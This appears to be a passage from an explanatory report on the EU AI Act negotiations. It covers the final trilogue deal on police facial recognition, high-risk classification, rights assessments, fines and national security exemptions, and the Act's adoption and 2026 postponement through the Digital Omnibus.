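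A judge must authorise each use in advance, and the police must limit it in time and place. They must also assess its effect on fundamental rights and register the system. In an emergency they may start before asking, but if the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the results. A separate urgency procedure lets police deploy a high-risk tool before it has passed its conformity assessment, the check that normally comes before a product goes on sale. Agence Europe describes this procedure as a sensitive point in the talks.

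Most of these conditions were already in the Council's offer, so it is hard to credit them all to Parliament's resistance in the last two days. Agence Europe judged that the Council had won on security. EDRi called the biometric package "at best lukewarm" and complained that the EU had taken steps to legalise live facial recognition for the first time. That complaint is only partly right, because the AI Act does not itself authorise any police force to use the technology. Each country must first pass its own law, and until it does, the ban there is complete.

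In EU Reporter, Breyer repeated his June argument about wanted lists and added that European arrest warrants for the listed offences cover more than 6,000 people. A judge who takes the limits of time and place seriously would still have to refuse permanent surveillance. But with so many people wanted, police will usually have a reason to request surveillance, so the protection depends heavily on the judges.

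### The same robber under four texts

Police looking for a man suspected of an armed robbery might want to use a station's live cameras, and then its recordings.

Under the Commission's proposal, the police could use both the live search and the search of recordings. Armed robbery is an arrest-warrant offence, so a court or an independent authority could approve the live search. In an emergency, the police could request approval during or after the search, with no deadline. They could search the recordings without a court's approval, as long as two people confirmed any match before anyone acted on it.

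Parliament's text ruled out the live search. It would probably have ruled out searching the recordings too, even though Benifei had assured members in June that police could still search footage after a serious crime. The text defined serious crimes by Article 83(1) of the EU treaty, which covers terrorism, trafficking, organised crime and a few other fields, but not robbery, so a search for a lone robber would not have qualified.

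The Council's offer allowed the police to carry out the live search with a judge's authorisation, which they could request up to 48 hours late in an emergency. They did not need a judge's authorisation to search recordings, but had to notify two authorities that they were using such a system.

The agreement of 8 December allowed the live search on similar terms. It also allowed a search of the recordings, because the man was a suspect in a serious crime. It was less clear whether a judge had to approve the search of the recordings, and the two sides soon found they had understood this differently.

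### What changed before the text became law

A week after the deal, Euractiv understood that police would need a judge's approval only for serious crimes and could otherwise just notify the data protection authorities. The Council's full text followed on 22 December. Hahn complained that it let police search recordings without court approval, contrary to what the negotiators had agreed, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*. She told Table.Media that Spain's conduct was "unspeakable".

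The January draft no longer tied searches of recorded footage to a list of crimes, as Galaxus' *EU* reported, and it gave police 48 hours to ask for authorisation. Both points remain in Article 26(10) of the adopted law. Police can search for someone suspected or convicted of any criminal offence, and approval can come from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" from facts directly linked to the offence. This is a large exception, because putting a name to an unknown face is often the whole purpose of a search. In the station case, detectives with footage of the robbery can run the man's face through their database without authorisation. They need it only if they already suspect him and want to follow him through the recordings.

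Article 26(10) does still forbid untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

The rules on live use became stricter in some ways and looser in others. Under the text in *Article 5 prohibited AI practices*, police have 24 hours to request late authorisation, half of what the Council had offered. In an emergency they may delay registering the system, and they can no longer delay the fundamental rights assessment. But an independent administrative authority can now give the authorisation, whereas the Council's offer and Parliament's announcement had included only judges. The first exception now also covers missing persons, which Lenaers had asked for in June, when Parliament voted it down.

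The ban on sorting people by sensitive traits also acquired an exception. European Union's *Article 5* (2024) exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired images, and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Maggiore and colleagues read this as allowing police to sort people by religion or politics. The law's preamble suggests a milder exception, giving sorting by hair or eye colour as examples, but the article's wording is loose enough for a government to try the wider reading.

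### The bans since February 2025

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published its interpretation, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which does not bind the courts. Under its rough test for distinguishing recorded use from live use, a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them.

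That test became important in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at prohibited assemblies, including the Budapest Pride march. Attending one is a minor offence, far less serious than those on the AI Act's list, so live identification would be illegal. Hungarian police send still images to a central database, and rights groups argued that the system was fast enough to count as live.

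The German state of Hesse passed a law in December 2024 that expressly permits live biometric identification. Its police began using it around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025 to look for missing people and victims and to prevent terrorist attacks. Denmark needs no such law under the AI Act because its opt-out from EU justice policy exempts its police from these provisions. Ireland has a partial exemption.

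*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that member states and the Commission share enforcement of the Act. National authorities, however, supervise the police. Rosamunde van Brakel, a scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Maggiore and colleagues that such oversight mostly begins after a violation. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker was less worried because a use that the Act does not ban may still violate a national constitution.

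In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, added bans from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out. Article 26(10) is one of those duties. If Parliament had kept searches of recorded footage among the bans in Article 5, its limits would have applied from February 2025. Until December 2027, only national law and the EU's data protection rules for police restrict such searches.

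## What else was settled by 8 December 2023, and did the agreement hold?

The December agreement also covered which AI systems count as high-risk, who must check their effect on people's rights, the exemptions for armies and intelligence services, and how large the fines can be. Most of these terms became law in 2024 with small changes, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months, days before they were due to start.

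### Thirty-seven hours of talks

The first sitting of the last round lasted 22 hours, until 1 p.m. on Thursday 7 December. The negotiators met again at 9 a.m. on Friday and finished shortly before midnight. Agence Europe put the total at more than 37 hours. Because the deal came so late in the day, Parliament's announcement gives the date as Friday, while the Council's press release is dated Saturday 9 December.

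Spain's presidency ended on 31 December, and the outgoing Parliament would hold its last sitting in April 2024, ahead of elections in June. By April, officials had to finish the drafting, lawyers had to check the text in 24 languages, and both institutions had to vote. If the talks had failed in December, Belgium, which took over the presidency in January, would have had only a few weeks to reach a deal, and after the election new members could have reopened the whole text. These deadlines put more pressure on Spain and the co-rapporteurs than on governments that were willing to wait.

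### How a system escapes high-risk status

By July the negotiators had agreed on the duties of companies that provide high-risk systems and on the role of technical standards. They needed until October to agree on which systems those duties would cover.

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, school admissions, credit, policing and border control. The Commission treated everything on the list as high-risk, which could have included a program that merely converts job applications into one format.

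The Council would have exempted a system whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament would instead have exempted a system that posed no significant risk of harm. A company that thought its system met this test would have had to send its reasons to the national authority, which would have had three months to object. A company that put a wrongly classified system on the market before that deadline could have been fined.

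In October the negotiators replaced both tests. Under the agreed text, a system on the list escapes if it poses no significant risk because its job is limited to one of these:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- improving something a person has already done, such as the language of a finished letter;
- spotting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing the human judgement;
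- preparing for an assessment that a person will make, for instance by translating files.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. This includes recruitment software that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to perform, but not software that reformats their CVs.

Parliament's own legal service criticised an October draft of these conditions, arguing that they left too much to the companies' judgement and created legal uncertainty. Parliament's negotiators still accepted the mechanism on 24 October and gave up the advance notification. A company now decides for itself whether its system is exempt, writes down its reasons and enters the system in an EU database with nine pieces of basic information. Benifei's former adviser Laura Caroli explains in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the entry is meant to make companies that use the exemption traceable. This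 is a much weaker check than Parliament's, because an authority would have received every such claim before the system went on sale and now has to look for doubtful ones afterwards.

Parliament did get systems meant to influence voters onto the list. It failed to add the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms.

### Rights assessments and complaints

Parliament wanted almost every organisation that uses a high-risk system to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which neither the Commission nor the Council had proposed. The organisation would have had to identify whom the system might harm, particularly among marginalised groups. Unless it was a small firm, it would also have had to give outside bodies six weeks to respond. If it could find no way to reduce the risks, it could not have used the system.

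The agreement kept the assessment but required it of far fewer organisations. Parliament's announcement highlights banks and insurers, and the law does cover credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. For other uses, only public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out an assessment. A private employer that ranks applicants with AI is using a high-risk system but does not have to carry one out. The six-week consultation and the express duty to abandon a system whose risks the organisation could not reduce were dropped.

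The agreement on complaints is closer to the Council's text than Parliament's announcement suggests. In 2022 the governments had accepted that anyone could complain to the national market surveillance authority, which would handle the complaint under its own procedures, and the agreement keeps much the same rule. Parliament also wanted a specific right to take the authority to court but did not get it, though people can still use any remedies available under national law. The right to an explanation was a real gain. For example, someone refused a loan because of a high-risk system can ask the bank what part the system played in the decision.

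### National security and the AI Office

The Commission and Parliament had excluded only military systems from the law. The Council wanted to exclude defence and national security as well, and it largely prevailed. Agence Europe reported that the military exemption would apply even when an outside contractor used the system. The Council's press release added that the law would not affect governments' powers over national security, or any body to which they entrust such work. The final text is more direct and excludes any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it.

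If an intelligence service used facial recognition in a railway station purely for national security, the Act's limits on live identification would not apply. The police could not claim this exemption when investigating an ordinary robbery, and a system used for both national security and civilian purposes would still be subject to the Act in its civilian use. But governments initially decide what counts as national security, and outsiders will have trouble checking those decisions.

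Parliament also wanted an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, while the Council preferred a board of national representatives. The agreement created both, but made the Office part of the Commission, with a panel of scientists to advise it.

### How large a fine can be

The law caps the fine for each kind of breach at a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher.

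| Breach | Commission and Council | Parliament | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | €30 million or 6% | €40 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect information | €10 million or 2% | €5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1.5% |

Every figure in the last column except the 7 percent is exactly halfway between the two positions. Parliament wanted higher fines than the governments did for banned uses but lower ones for most other breaches (it kept €20 million or 4 percent for breaches of the data and transparency rules).

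A company with a turnover of €2 billion that uses a banned system can be fined up to €140 million, because 7 percent of its turnover is more than the fixed sum of €35 million. If turnover is below €500 million, the fixed sum is the maximum, because 7 percent comes to less than that. At €400 million, for example, it would be €28 million.

For small firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures rather than the higher. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €350,000. The final text also reduced the last percentage in the table from 1.5% to 1%.

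### From a political deal to a law

By 9 December the negotiators had made a set of decisions but had not finished the text. Agence Europe expected the ambassadors to examine the text on 15 December and approve it in January. Officials needed longer, and they were still negotiating some points in those weeks, as the dispute over recorded footage showed.

Caroli gives another example, a paragraph that let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to check the systems for bias. EU data protection law normally forbids this unless the company has a specific legal basis. The Commission wanted to call the paragraph an "additional legal basis", and according to Caroli it was still trying in January 2024, when the negotiators were finishing the preamble. Parliament's team resisted because it intended the paragraph to add safeguards, not to create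 a new legal basis for processing the data.

The French government was still unhappy with the rules for general-purpose models. On 11 December President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. In Germany, Wissing's liberal party had doubts, and the coalition did not agree to support the text until the end of January. Four governments that together represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent between them, so they needed only one more government. After Germany decided in favour, France had little chance of forming such a group.

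The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Abstentions had fallen from 93 in June 2023, so the compromise with the governments had made the bill slightly more popular among members, although 18 more voted against it. The Council adopted the bill on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

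Under the 2024 law, the duties for high-risk systems on the list would have started on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products a year later. On 19 November 2025 the Commission, in its draft of the Digital Omnibus, proposed delaying both. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission wanted the delay because member states had not done enough to implement the law and companies needed time to adapt.

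Technical standards were late too. They matter because a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. According to Marcelin, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

Caroli thought the standards got too much of the blame in the debate. The law could have applied without them, because companies can show compliance in other ways. But it needed national authorities to enforce it, and governments had been slow to appoint them. If Caroli is right, the governments that agreed to the timetable in 2023 were a large part of the reason it failed.

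The Commission proposed that the duties start six months after it decided that the standards and other support were ready for systems on the list, and a year after that decision for AI in products. If it made no decision, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, the final dates given by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Caroli objected that this would give companies a strong reason to delay the standards. Parliament's new rapporteurs, Arba Kokalari of the EPP and Michael McNamara of Renew Europe, also objected to the movable date, according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*. In March 2026 Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a position with fixed dates. The fixed dates it obtained are the latest ones the Commission had proposed.

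The new law took effect just six days before the old deadline, on 27 July according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Caroli had argued that the Commission should postpone the duties in a separate, quick amendment, because a slow negotiation over the whole package might let the old rules apply for a few months. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May, and MEPs gave their final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, though this time 174 abstained.

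Caroli noted that the Socialists, Renew Europe and the Greens had all reacted strongly against leaked drafts of the proposal. In *La costruzione dell'AI Act*, Benifei (2025) named legal certainty among the foundations of the European model that the Act was meant to reaffirm. McNamara defended the postponement, saying that it established legal certainty while preserving the Act's architecture. The Commission called its amendments "technical in nature", but Caroli answered that some of them reopened points that had taken a very delicate political negotiation to settle.

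The clearest case is the paragraph on sensitive data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) now calls it a legal basis and extends it to providers of other AI systems and models, where strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. This goes further than the change the Commission sought and failed to get in January 2024. The Commission had also wanted to abolish the database entry for systems exempted from high-risk status, but the final law keeps it in a shorter form.

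Machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission can add requirements for AI under the machinery law (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The definition of a safety component is also narrower, so AI that only assists a user or improves a product's performance will not automatically count as high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone.

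Some critics wanted the changes to go further. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but also wanted a higher computing threshold for systemic risk. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had only gained time. Raposo argues that the law's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. Most of those requirements are still as negotiators agreed them in 2023, and companies now have until December 2027 to meet them or persuade the EU to change them again.
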